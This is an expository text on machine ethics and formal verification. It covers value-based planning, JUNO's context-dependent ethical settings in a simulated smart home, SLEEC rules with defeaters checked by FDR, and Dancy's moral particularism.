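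These principles mostly judge a plan by its final state. If a robot frightens a patient partway through the plan but the patient is calm by the end, the fright does not count unless the modeller adds a fact that records it.

In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write values in temporal logic, so that a value can be about any moment of the plan. For example, "never do anything dangerous" is □¬dangerous. The designers sort the values into levels of priority, and a program compares two plans level by level, starting at the top. At the first level where the plans satisfy different values, a plan is better if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value at that level that the other doesn't, they are incomparable.

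In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which delays the delivery, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near an operating theatre, dangerous. Away from the theatre, asking satisfies three of the robot's four values and goals:

| Value or goal | Ask, then move | Sound the horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Never do anything dangerous | yes | yes |
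| Never annoy anyone | yes | no |
| Reach the destination | yes | yes |
| Reach it without delay | no | yes |

When all four values are at the same level, the two plans are incomparable and both are undominated. Grandi and colleagues also define a version that counts satisfied values, and under it the plans tie at three each.

The robot chooses between asking and sounding its horn according to its priorities. On an ordinary delivery, not annoying people ranks above the robot's goals, so it asks. For an urgent operation, the designers can move the goals up a level, and the robot sounds its horn. Near the operating theatre, it asks even when the delivery is urgent, because avoiding danger remains the top priority.

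Comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, but deciding whether any plan up to a given length is better than a given one is PSPACE-complete. A robot can therefore easily explain why it chose to ask rather than use its horn, by naming the values that decided it. Proving that it had no better option may be very hard. These are worst-case results, and small problems may still be easy.

Grandi and colleagues assume that one agent acts in a known environment where every action has a definite effect. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses partially ordered temporal goals when effects are uncertain. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) first finds the undominated policies (functions that give an action for every state) and then evaluates them by ethical argument.

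### Good choices that add up to a bad run

An agent can choose an undominated plan every time and still do worse than it needed to. The replanning aircraft did this when it turned down the chapel landing (B) in favor of the nesting ground (A), then accepted a more destructive landing at the chapel (B⁻). B is better than B⁻, and A is incomparable with both.

| Choice | Options | The aircraft picks | Is another option better? |
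|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wind shifts | B, A | A | no |
| After the wind shifts | A, B⁻ | B⁻ | no |

Each choice passes the check for dominated plans, but the aircraft ends up with B⁻ when it could have had B.

Philosophers usually discuss this as a series of trades, in which someone swaps B for A and then A for B⁻. They call such a series a money pump because a trader could use it to take the person's money for nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that this one is *non-forcing*, meaning that the person may refuse a trade at some point without acting irrationally. A tester might therefore watch an agent that breaks ties at random and never see the loss. A model checker that tries every way of breaking the ties would find it, if given the right property to check.

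That property has to cover the whole run. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a suitable rule: an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything strictly worse than that option. In temporal logic, for every pair of options where x is better than y:

□(turned_down(x) → □¬choose(y))

The aircraft breaks this rule when it picks B⁻, because it has turned down B. If it keeps to A, it satisfies the rule and gives up nothing better, since it does not rank B⁻ above A.

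Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as "better" is transitive and the agent foresees its choices and plans for them. Suppose the agent turned down X and now faces Y and Z. Because it planned ahead, at least one of these is not worse than X. If the rule excluded Y for being worse than X, and so made the agent take Z, which is worse than Y, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X. This contradicts the assumption that at least one of the two is not worse than X.

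An aircraft cannot predict every change in the wind. After rejecting the chapel, it may find that the nesting ground has flooded and that every option still within reach is worse than B. The rule would then forbid every landing. Designers can add an exception for cases in which every available plan is worse than one the agent rejected earlier.

With this exception, the rule never conflicts with the demand to avoid dominated plans, even if the agent has no foresight. Suppose the rule allows plan p but excludes a better plan q. It excludes q because q is worse than some option x that the agent turned down. But p is worse than q, so p is also worse than x, and the rule would have excluded p too. So no excluded plan is better than an allowed one, and the agent can always find an allowed plan that is undominated.

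The rule also helps when the options are incomparable because people disagree. Gustafsson discusses an example from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. In the letters used here, one ranking is A, B, B⁻ from best to worst, and the other is B, B⁻, A. Swapping B for A is an improvement on the first ranking, and swapping A for B⁻ is an improvement on the second, but together the swaps replace B with B⁻, which both rankings place below B. Similarly, if the villagers and the wardens took turns choosing the wildlife drone's route, they could end up with one that both groups consider worse than the original.

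### Should a choice depend on the past?

Under this rule, what an agent may do depends on its history. Suppose two aircraft have the same fuel, the same ranking and the same two landings in reach, A and B⁻. If one of them turned down B earlier, it must land at A, while the other may choose either. Landing at B⁻ does the same damage whichever aircraft does it, so it is hard to see why an option that no longer exists should affect what is right now.

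Gustafsson raises a related difficulty, arguing that if a series of choices is irrational but the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. People never choose a whole series at once, so a ban on the series that never ruled out a particular choice could not guide anyone. Thornley's rule does give guidance at a definite moment, because it rules out the choice that picks B⁻, but applying it requires considering earlier choices. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on LessWrong, makes the opposite complaint, challenging the assumption that an agent has no memory.

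The objection has less force for an engineer. The rule implies only that this aircraft has managed its choices badly if it ends up with B⁻, not that B⁻ is wrong in itself. Memory is also not unusual in these programs, since ETHAN already records the plans it has tried. Recording rejected plans as well makes checking harder, because n options can produce up to 2ⁿ different records, and each may add states to the model. An investigator would also need the aircraft's log to judge its last choice.

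Designers can avoid the need for memory by ranking all the options in advance, for example A, then B, then B⁻. An agent that always takes the highest-ranked option will never swap A for B⁻. Any complete order works as long as it keeps every comparison in the original ranking. However, the program then treats the nesting ground as better than the chapel in every case, although nobody has made that judgement. A program that instead records rejected options leaves the two unranked and restricts the aircraft's later choices only as far as its earlier ones require.

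Both solutions assume the ranking stays the same throughout the run. If the aircraft turns down B over open country and then enters a context with different ethical concerns, B may no longer be better than B⁻. The record would then forbid a landing for a reason that no longer applies.

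## Ethical settings that switch with the context

ETHAN had a separate list of concerns for each phase of flight, but its designers gave no general account of how an agent should switch between sets of ethical settings. Dennis and colleagues gave one in 2021 with JUNO, a BDI-style agent that rebuilds its ethical encoding from its current beliefs each time it chooses an action. They tried JUNO out in a simulated smart home.

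### A guard and an update

If a program reasons entirely in logic, its designers can add a condition such as "if it is night" to any rule. Many ethical reasoners instead use a table of utilities or a ranking, which can't include such conditions. Dennis and colleagues put the condition outside the table or ranking, in a pair ⟨φ, f⟩ called a *context specification*. The guard φ is a logical formula that is true in the context, and the update function f takes one ethical encoding and returns another that suits the context.

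The first example is a reasoner that saves electricity. Every ten minutes, it looks for lights that are on and switches them off if the total utility of doing so is above zero. Having the lights off is always worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and in the evening, but 0 at night, when people don't need to see.

| Context | Lights off | Poor visibility | Total for switching off | Decision |
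|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | does not arise | 1 | switch off |
| Evening | 1 | −10 | −9 | leave on |
| Night | 1 | 0 | 1 | switch off |

Day and evening use the same encoding, and the decisions differ only because a room is still bright without its lamp during the day. The facts stay the same between evening and night, so the new decision comes entirely from the new encoding.

If a fire breaks out at eleven at night, the reasoner still switches the lights off. To prevent this, the designers have to add a fire context, which will sometimes apply at the same time as the night context.

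### How HERA judges an action

JUNO uses HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) for ethical judgement, a software library described by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. A designer describes a choice with true-or-false variables for the actions, the background facts and the consequences. Each consequence has a *mechanism*, a formula specifying when it occurs, such as "people can see if it is day or the lights are on". No consequence may depend on itself, even indirectly, so HERA can always calculate an action's consequences.

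HERA also has to identify what causes what. It counts x as a cause of y if both are true and y becomes false when HERA sets x to false and recalculates. This is called a *but-for* cause, and the test misses some real causes. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives the example of shooting someone who is already about to die of poison. The victim would have died anyway, so the shot is not a but-for cause of the death.

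The library contains several ethical theories because its developers doubt that anyone should pick a single "right" theory for robots. Lindner and colleagues argue that a plan that is permissible under several theories is likely to be acceptable to more people, and that a robot can hesitate and ask a human when its theories conflict.

The utilitarian reasoner permits whichever options have the highest total utility. The Kantian reasoner implements Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen define the terms as follows:

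- An action treats a person as a *means* if it affects them, for better or worse, through something that helps to cause the action's goal.
- An action treats a person as an *end* if at least one of its goals benefits them and none of its goals harms them.
- An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end.

In one of their examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. Everyone gains, but the reasoner classifies the gift as impermissible because Alice's happiness is not one of Bob's goals. If Bob also wants Alice to be happy, the same gift is permissible. The JUNO paper's version of the definition is slightly weaker because it omits the requirement that no goal harms the person.

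### One pass through the cycle

A JUNO model contains HERA's variables and mechanisms, along with four things that a context can change: the utilities, how actions and consequences affect people, the system's goals, and the facts assumed to hold. HERA's Kantian reasoner needs a list of goals for each action, and Dennis and colleagues found that users had difficulty writing one. JUNO therefore derives the list, counting a consequence as a goal of an action if it is one of the system's goals and the action causes it.

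Each time it acts, JUNO goes through these steps:

1. *Perceive.* It adds what the sensors now report to its beliefs, and drops earlier perceptions that they no longer report.
2. *Infer.* It applies its inference rules to derive further beliefs.
3. *Reset.* It discards the current model and goes back to a default one.
4. *Update.* It applies the update function of every context specification whose guard is true.
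5. *Judge.* It builds a HERA model with one option for each action, and HERA returns the permissible actions.
6. *Select.* It picks one of these. If there are none, it does nothing.
7. *Act.* It carries out the action, then removes any beliefs that the action has dealt with, such as an obligation it has now met.

The reset is needed because an update can replace utilities and effects on people, but it can only add goals and facts. In a second example, the default model gives people's safety a utility of 50, being able to see 10, and using electricity −1. The day context adds the fact that people can see, and the night context reduces the utility of seeing to 0. Suppose there is no fire, so everyone is safe, and turning on the lights wakes nobody.

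| Context | Lights off | Lights on | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 60 | 59 | off |
| Evening (default model only) | 50 | 59 | on |
| Night | 50 | 49 | off |

Without the reset, the fact that people can see would remain in the model after sunset. Leaving the lights off would still appear worth 60, so the house would leave its residents in the dark.

Two results follow from the design of the cycle, without model checking. First, every setting in the HERA model comes from either the default model or a context that currently applies. Second, JUNO carries out only actions that the reasoner has classified as permissible, except that it does nothing when no action is permissible.

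### When two guards are true

JUNO applies the matching updates one after another. If two of them gave the same consequence different utilities, the later one would win, and the house's ethics would depend on the order of lines in a file, like the toy robot's choice between stopping and following a path. To prevent this, Dennis and colleagues require the set of context specifications to be *consistent*. For any two specifications ⟨φ, f⟩ and ⟨φ′, f′⟩ whose guards can both be true:

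- if f and f′ both set the utility of a consequence, they set it to the same number;
- if f and f′ both set how something affects a person, they agree on whether the effect is good or bad.

The order of the updates then makes no difference, because they assign the same values wherever they overlap, and the goals and facts they add accumulate. JUNO needs to process each specification only once per cycle, so adding contexts adds little computation while the system runs.

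However, the requirement also rules out reasonable specifications. A designer who wants the lights kept on during a fire at night might add a fire context in which poor visibility is again worth −10. The night context sets it to 0, and both contexts apply when a house is on fire at night, so the set is inconsistent. The designer could change the guard for night to "night and no fire", but each new exception makes the guard longer. If someone is ill and needs to find the bathroom, it becomes "night, no fire and nobody ill". A context can override the default model but not another context, even when it is more urgent or more specific. Rules with defeaters (circumstances in which one rule gives way to another) allow this kind of override directly.

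It may be unclear whether two guards can both be true. If evening and night are separate inputs, a faulty clock could set both to true. The lighting example gives poor visibility a different utility in the evening than at night, so it is consistent only if something rules out both being true at once.

The requirement also doesn't compare goals. One context might add the goal that the children are asleep and another the goal that they are playing, and the set would still count as consistent. This matters most to the Kantian reasoner, whose verdicts depend on goals.

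### A games console and three theories

The smart home in the main case study can turn on the lights, turn on a games console, or evacuate the residents. It has contexts for day, people being awake at night, fire, noise, and a parent who wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. Children playing on the console are quiet, which helps the parent in either case.

The case comes from a 2018 poster, Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, which considers a mother who hasn't yet wrapped her presents. In this version, playing video games is bad for the child but keeps the child quiet. The house can turn on the console, turn on the console and remind the mother about the presents, or do nothing. Three theories give three answers:

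- The *utilitarian* reasoner turns on the console without a reminder, because the mother will then watch her favourite programme, which has a higher utility than wrapping.
- The *Kantian* reasoner turns on the console and reminds her, because the child benefits from the presents.
- *Double effect* favours doing nothing, because both of the other options use something bad for the child to achieve something good.

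When theories disagree like this, Bentzen and colleagues suggest involving a human or letting one theory override the others.

In the 2021 study, the utilitarian house does nothing on an ordinary day, turns on the lights in the evening, and evacuates if there is a fire. If the children are noisy and a parent wants to watch television or wrap presents, it turns on the console, unless the house is on fire. The Kantian house turns on the console only if the parent wants to wrap presents. If the parent wants to watch television, the children's playing is a means to a goal that does nothing for them. They are then in Alice's position, so the action is forbidden even in the evening, when they are allowed screen time and playing is good for them.

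The Kantian reasoner can only veto actions. On a quiet evening, no available action uses anyone merely as a means, so all of them pass. Dennis and colleagues note that the house would then be as likely to evacuate everyone as to turn on the lights. They therefore added a second stage, in which the utilitarian reasoner picks the best action that the Kantian one has not vetoed, so the "Kantian" house is a hybrid of the two.

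Lindner and Bentzen had proposed a more Kantian way to choose, based on the duty to further other people's ends. Their *meritorious principle* selects, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. If someone is drowning, the ban on using people permits both rescuing them and walking past, but the meritorious principle requires the rescue. It would also choose evacuation in a fire, but it wouldn't help on the quiet evening. Safety is the default model's only goal, and the residents are already safe, so none of the house's actions causes their safety. All actions tie at zero people benefited, and a random choice could still send the family into the street. The utilitarian second stage avoids this because it counts the value of being able to see.

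### What AJPF proved about fires

Dennis and colleagues checked one safety property:

□(**B** fire → ◇**D** evacuate)

The operator **D** means that the agent has attempted an action, so the property means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the house. AJPF varied the facts in the guards and inference rules in every combination and order, so a fire could start by day or at night, with the children quiet or noisy, and during any other change. The property held for both the utilitarian and the Kantian house.

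This improves substantially on testing each context separately, since a fault might appear only if a fire starts while a parent is wrapping presents at night. The proof also covers the switching itself, including whether a goal or utility wrongly remains from an earlier context.

The result for the Kantian house depends on the utilitarian second stage. Kant's rule permits doing nothing in a fire, because doing nothing uses nobody as a means. If the house instead chose at random among the permitted actions, in some run it would never attempt to evacuate, and AJPF would return that run as a counterexample.

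The property also requires only that the agent try to evacuate people. A house that repeatedly announced an evacuation in complete darkness would satisfy it, even though people might not be able to see their way out. A stronger property would also require the agent to believe that people can leave.

### The evacuation that double effect rejected

Darkness was the problem in the double-effect house that would not evacuate. Dennis and Fisher give a simplified model of it with these mechanisms:

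- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or there is daylight.
- People leave the house if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it.

Safety is still worth 10 and having the lights on is still worth −1, while everything else is worth 0. The model also lists the intended effect of each action. An evacuation attempt is intended to make people leave, and turning on the lights is intended to result in the lights being on.

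Suppose there is a fire and no daylight. If the house does nothing, the total is 0. If it only turns on the lights, the total is −1. If it only attempts an evacuation, people stay inside because they cannot see, so the total is 0. If it does both, people get out, and the total is 10 − 1 = 9.

Double effect has five conditions, and an action must meet all of them:

- *Acceptable act*: the action itself does not have negative utility.
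- *No intended harm*: no intended effect has negative utility.
- *An intended good*: at least one intended effect has positive utility.
- *No harmful means*: no effect with negative utility causes one with positive utility.
- *Positive balance*: the utilities of all the effects add up to more than zero.

All four options meet the first condition. The table shows how they do on the others.

| Option | Total | No intended harm | An intended good | No harmful means | Positive balance |
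|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | met | not met | met | not met |
| Lights only | −1 | not met | not met | met | not met |
| Evacuation attempt only | 0 | met | not met | met | not met |
| Both | 9 | not met | not met | not met | met |

Dennis and Fisher blame the ban on harmful means, because the lights have negative utility and are a but-for cause of people's safety.

The model as printed has two further faults. "Lights on" is listed as an intended effect, so its utility of −1 also violates the ban on intended harm. And the only other intended effect, people leaving, has a utility of 0, so the model contains no intended good. This last fault would block an evacuation even in daylight. (The printed formulas for intended harm and harmful means are stricter than the wording beside them. The table follows the wording, which agrees with HERA's earlier definition.)

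The printed model is a simplification, so the full program may have had other values. In lecture slides about the same house, Dennis gives leaving the house a utility of −1. With that value, leaving would be a harmful means to safety, and double effect would again forbid evacuation in daylight. The 2021 case study avoids this problem by using a context. Its fire specification changes the utility of leaving from slightly negative to 0.

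### Repairing the model

The repair that Dennis and Fisher favour gives "lights on" a utility of 0 and its further effect, "electricity used", a utility of −1. The total is still 9, but the ban on harmful means no longer rules out the evacuation, and there is no longer an intended harm. The evacuation still has no intended good, so the printed model would reject it until someone listed people's safety as an intended effect.

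The repair of moving a bad effect one step down the causal chain may permit too much. In the trolley problem, one could say that the big man's body stops the trolley and that his death is only a further consequence of the collision. His death would then no longer be a means to saving the five, and pushing him might be permitted. A designer who uses this repair for electricity needs a reason not to use it for deaths, and the formal conditions do not provide one.

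The designers could instead have the fire context set the utility of the lights to 0, as it already does for leaving the house. This would not change the model of cause and effect, but they would have to find every step of the evacuation that has even a small negative utility. If unlocking the front door had a utility of −1 because it lets in the cold, the house would again fail to evacuate.

HERA's other theories handle the original model differently. The utilitarian reasoner chooses to turn on the lights and evacuate, since 9 is the highest total. HERA also has a principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, that permits every undominated option. It compares good and bad consequences one by one, without adding them up. Evacuating with the lights on has a good consequence that doing nothing lacks, but also a bad one, so neither option dominates the other. The principle would therefore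 permit both evacuating everyone and leaving them in the burning house to save electricity.

### Why approval was not enough

Each line of the faulty model looks reasonable. Lights use electricity, people need to see to get out, and many people would accept that one shouldn't do harm as a means to something good. The evacuation fails only when the model combines these claims. A resident would probably have approved the settings if asked. Dennis and Fisher admit they missed the problem because they had not fully grasped the conditions of double effect. They think many people without training in this kind of reasoning would miss it too, even if someone translated the model into ordinary language.

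This is why they still want verification after approval. The fire property is a better safeguard here because a resident can agree that a house should evacuate in a fire without understanding any theory of ethics. If AJPF checked that property on the double-effect house, it would return a run in which a fire starts in the dark and the house never attempts to evacuate. The resident could see at once that something was wrong. But somebody still has to think of the property, and few ethical requirements are as uncontroversial as evacuating a burning building.

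One could also ask people about their values more thoroughly before building the system. Dennis and Fisher reply that this is not always possible, for example if the system learns its users' values after they install it.

### When no action is permissible

Because double effect rejects all four options, JUNO falls back on doing nothing, which is one of the four. The general guarantee about permissible actions still holds, since it makes an exception for this fallback, but doing nothing leaves the people in the house. Lindner and colleagues consider double effect inapplicable to refraining from action, because refraining has no direct consequences in their models. On their view, the theory has not approved the fallback either.

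Doing nothing is a sensible default when a household agent is deciding whether to turn on a games console, but it would be much worse for an aircraft that is running out of fuel. ETHAN avoids this problem by treating its concerns as soft constraints, so it always has a least bad plan. JUNO's designers could keep doing nothing as the fallback and use AJPF to prove that the agent never resorts to it while believing that someone is in danger. If the proof failed, the counterexample would show which combination of contexts had left the agent without a permissible action.

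### Contexts that nobody listed

Like the toy robot that had no input for railway lines, JUNO cannot respond to a context that nobody listed. During a gas leak, for example, it might turn on the lights as usual in the evening, although a spark from a switch can ignite gas.

Designers must also remove each conflict between contexts before JUNO can run, because of the consistency requirement. Dennis and colleagues call the handling of conflicting contexts an open issue. Their general framework allows for a method of merging conflicting encodings but does not specify one.

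JUNO also keeps the same ethical theory in every context and changes only that theory's settings. Bentzen, one of its designers, had earlier gone further in *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics* (2016), arguing that different theories suit different contexts. A robot in most civilian settings would follow a version of the Pareto principle, while a robot in a disaster or a war might need double effect or, very rarely, utilitarianism. Bentzen acknowledges that precise criteria for telling such contexts apart are hard to find. The smart home shows that the choice of theory matters too. A fire is the kind of emergency in which a robot might switch to double effect, and double effect kept the residents inside.

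Autili and colleagues see a problem with fixing ethical settings at design time at all. They propose that designers instead specify *meta-requirements*, which govern how a system acquires, represents, updates and enforces people's ethical preferences while it runs. The design would leave "empty slots" for preferences that nobody can know in advance. JUNO provides part of this, because a user can add a context specification without rewriting the reasoner. But it cannot detect that a specification is missing, and a proof about the old specifications does not automatically cover a new one.

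How users could write the settings is still an open question. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues report in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop* that a panel at a January 2026 meeting in Singapore discussed how end users might specify the values of their agents. In a shared house, a parent, a child and a lodger might each write a specification for "evening". JUNO's consistency requirement would detect any disagreement about utilities, but the three would have to settle it themselves.

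## Ethical rules with written exceptions

JUNO's contexts cannot override one another, so its designers have to write every exception into a guard, such as "night and no fire". People usually state the rule first and the exception afterwards, as in "turn off the lights at night, unless there is a fire". Researchers at the University of York and their collaborators have built a language for writing rules with such exceptions, which are called defeaters, and tools that check the rules against each other and against a model of the agent. They call these SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements.

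### The form of a rule

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, describe the language, which they developed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. A specification first declares what the agent can sense and do. *Events* happen at a particular moment, such as a camera starting. *Measures* are values that the agent can look up at any time, such as the temperature. The rules then combine these, using up to five parts:

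- *when* introduces the trigger, an event that may come with a condition on the measures;
- *then* introduces the response, an event that must or must not happen;
- *within* sets a deadline;
- *otherwise* gives a fallback if the deadline passes;
- *unless* introduces a defeater, with or without a replacement response.

The team's running example is a firefighting drone. If the drone's camera starts when a person is nearby, one rule requires the drone to sound an alarm within two seconds or, failing that, go home. The fallback covers problems such as a broken loudspeaker. A response that forbids something must have a time limit, because otherwise a single trigger would disable that capability permanently.

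Another rule has two defeaters:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
  unless personNearby then GoHome
  unless temperature > 35
```

The last "unless" takes priority, so one reads the conditions from the bottom up.

| Above 35 °C | Person nearby | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | sound the alarm |
| no | yes | go home |
| yes | no | nothing |
| yes | yes | nothing |

Sounding the alarm close to a person, who is probably a firefighter, would be antisocial, so the drone leaves instead. A temperature above 35 °C suggests a fire, which matters more than a bystander's privacy, so the drone may then film freely. Swapping the two "unless" clauses would change only the last row, but the drone would then have to abandon a fire whenever somebody was near it.

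A defeater without a replacement response cancels the whole rule, not just the exception before it. This is easy to get wrong, as two rules for the team's other example show. A robot helps a person with a physical impairment to get dressed, and it also controls the curtains and calls for help after a fall. When the user asks for the curtains to be opened, it must open them, unless the user is underdressed, in which case it must refuse, unless the user is very distressed, in which case it must open them after all. The last clause restores the original response by repeating it. The rule about falls does not:

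```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
  unless not assentToSupportCalls
  unless emergency
```

Getir Yaman and colleagues say this rule requires the user's assent except in an emergency. But under their semantics, "emergency" takes priority and has no response attached, so the rule requires nothing in an emergency. A robot that left an unconscious person on the floor would comply. The last clause needs to end with "then SupportCalled within 1 minutes". The robot's model passed the check against the printed rule, but we can't infer anything from that result about how the robot would behave in an emergency.

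### How the checker compares rules

A tool translates each rule into tock-CSP, a notation that describes a process by the events it allows and their order. A special event, *tock*, marks the passing of one second. The process for a rule works as follows:

1. It waits for the trigger and restricts nothing until then.
2. When the trigger event happens, it reads any measures in the trigger's condition. If the condition is false, it goes back to waiting.
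3. It reads the measures in the defeaters and selects the response that applies.
4. It allows only behaviour that fits this response, and then starts again.

A model checker called FDR looks for a conflict between two rules by running their processes side by side. An event that both rules mention can happen only if both allow it. The rules conflict if FDR can reach a state in which nothing more can happen, or in which only time can pass.

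Suppose one rule requires the drone to go home within a minute if its battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 °C, and another forbids it to go home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. FDR finds a run in which the battery becomes critical at 20 °C and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the first rule requires the drone to go home while the second still forbids it. The rules are consistent in Marcus's sense, because both could be obeyed in a world where the alarm never sounds at a time that makes them conflict, but FDR still reports the conflict.

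The check is stricter than ordinary language in that a rule blocks the other events it mentions while its required response is pending. Getir Yaman and colleagues give two rules that both mention the alarm and going home. When a person is nearby and the temperature is 33 °C, one rule requires the drone to go home and the other requires the alarm. Someone given both orders would sound the alarm and leave, but FDR reports a conflict because each rule blocks the other's response.

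FDR also finds redundant rules. A rule is redundant if another rule already forbids everything it forbids. For example, "sound the alarm" is redundant alongside "sound the alarm within two seconds" when both rules have the same triggers.

Finally, FDR can check the agent against a rule. The developers supply a model of the agent's software, for example in RoboChart, a diagram notation for robots. Another tool translates RoboChart models into tock-CSP. FDR then tests whether the rule allows every run of the model, ignoring events that the rule doesn't mention. The drone failed this check against the five-minute rule. In the counterexample, it sounds its alarm, its battery becomes critical a second later, and it flies home.

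### The drone and the dressing robot

Five experts, with backgrounds in ethics, law, psychology and engineering, wrote rules for the two machines. The team added some of its own.

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules from the team | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after repairs | 9 | 16 |
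| Rules checked against the model | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the model broke | 1 | 1 |
| Reported time for checks against the model | 14 seconds (two rules) | 863 seconds (four rules) |

The experts confirmed that every conflict and redundancy was real, though many had mundane causes. The drone can do only a few things, so several experts wrote similar rules for it. The dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because experts wrote the same rule using different names for the same capability. The counts therefore reflect the difficulty of drafting rules separately more than they reflect ethical disagreement.

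FDR could check only two of the drone's nine rules and five of the robot's sixteen. Most of the others could not be checked because they used capabilities that the models lacked. The team had encouraged the experts to imagine future capabilities.

The rule that the dressing robot broke applies when a user gives up getting dressed. The robot has two minutes to get the user to agree to try again. If the user doesn't agree, the robot must call support, provided the user consents. The rule blocks support calls during those two minutes, but an engineer had also designed the robot to call support within a minute of a fall. The design and the rule therefore conflicted if the user fell and then gave up dressing. A domain expert judged the one-minute limit too strict, and the team relaxed it to resolve the conflict.

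This seems the wrong repair, because someone lying on the floor would wait longer for help due to a rule about clothes. A slower design could also break the one-minute limit in the printed rule about falls. Adding the defeater "unless the user has fallen" to the dressing rule would be better.

The conflict check had not reported a conflict between the rule about falls and the rule about dressing, because it defines a state as a conflict only if no event can resolve it. Here the user might still agree to try again, which would remove the block. The check therefore misses cases in which obeying both rules depends on someone's cooperation.

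FDR compares the rules in pairs, and only if both mention the same capability. The dressing robot's 21 rules gave 49 such pairs, and checking them all for conflicts and redundancy took at most 2,300 seconds. Longer deadlines make this much slower, because the measures can change with every tock. When all the deadlines were four times as long, the checks took up to 19,123 seconds. The redundancy check on the full set did not finish within six hours when the deadlines were eight times as long.

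Comparing rules in pairs can also miss a conflict among three of them. Suppose one rule requires the drone to sound its alarm within two seconds or otherwise go home within a minute, a second forbids the alarm for five minutes, and a third forbids going home for five minutes. The drone can obey any two of these rules but not all three.

### Finding the exceptions that experts missed

A second method analyses all the rules together, and also lets designers declare harms that the rules must prevent and purposes that they must leave achievable. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a care robot that must call emergency support if it finds a person on the floor, unless the person does not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot would never call for help for someone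 who was unconscious. The analysis detects the problem because the rule makes it impossible to achieve one of the robot's declared purposes, getting help for an unresponsive person.

The designers had treated a lack of assent as a refusal, much as the closed-world assumption treats missing information as false. The repaired rule bans calling only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot must then be able to tell whether someone is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

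Calinescu and colleagues also found that the ban could prevent the robot from calling for help if a smoke alarm went off soon after the fall. They suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves enough time to meet the two-minute deadline for a fire. But this weakens the protection for people who refuse help when there is no fire. A defeater that lifts the ban when there is smoke would keep the full ban in place for them.

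Declaring a robot's purposes helps designers find missing exceptions, because they can often say what the robot is for without foreseeing everything that could interfere. This works only for declared purposes. The tool that supports this analysis, *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), is designed for lawyers, ethicists and philosophers as well as engineers, and builds on components already used in nine case studies.

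Language models can help with some of the drafting problems. The SLEEC language treats every capability as independent, so a checker does not treat calling an ambulance as a way of calling for help. If one rule requires a call for help and another bans calling an ambulance, the checker may treat the rules as unrelated. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) adds relations between capabilities to SLEEC and uses a language model to extract them from written descriptions.

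FDR's counterexamples are also hard to read without training. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool in which a language model explains each counterexample in plain language and suggests two repairs. The researchers tried it with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology, who had 25 minutes to fix four planted problems. With the tool, both groups fixed all four, one of them in half the time. Without it, on a different set of rules, each group had fixed two when time ran out. The difference is encouraging, but there were only two groups, and both used the tool first. The study also didn't test whether a language model can think of an exception that the experts missed, because the researchers had planted the problems.

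### Dancy's argument against relying on principles

Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they leave open how designers could know when they have written enough defeaters. Philosophers have long debated whether such a list could be complete. *Generalists* hold that moral judgement depends on principles, and *moral particularists* deny this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* traces particularism to the observation that principles often have exceptions, which often have exceptions themselves. SLEEC expresses these as nested "unless" clauses.

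Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, sets out the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. The main argument goes roughly like this:

1. A feature that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. Dancy calls this the *holism of reasons*.
2. Moral reasons work in the same way as other reasons.
3. A moral principle requires a feature to count in the same way wherever it appears.
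4. So moral reasons do not need principles in order to count.
5. Therefore moral judgement does not depend on a supply of principles, and no finite set of them need cover every case.

Dancy supports the first premise with the example of something that looks red. Normally this is a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe that the thing is blue. Looking red is then no reason at all to believe that the thing is red, rather than a reason that has been outweighed.

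The second premise is more controversial. Dancy argues that it would be strange if moral thinking had a logic of its own, and he also gives moral examples. Having promised to do something is usually a reason to do it, but it may not be if you have promised not to keep your next three promises. Wiping someone's brow is usually considerate, but that seems to be no reason to wipe a torturer's.

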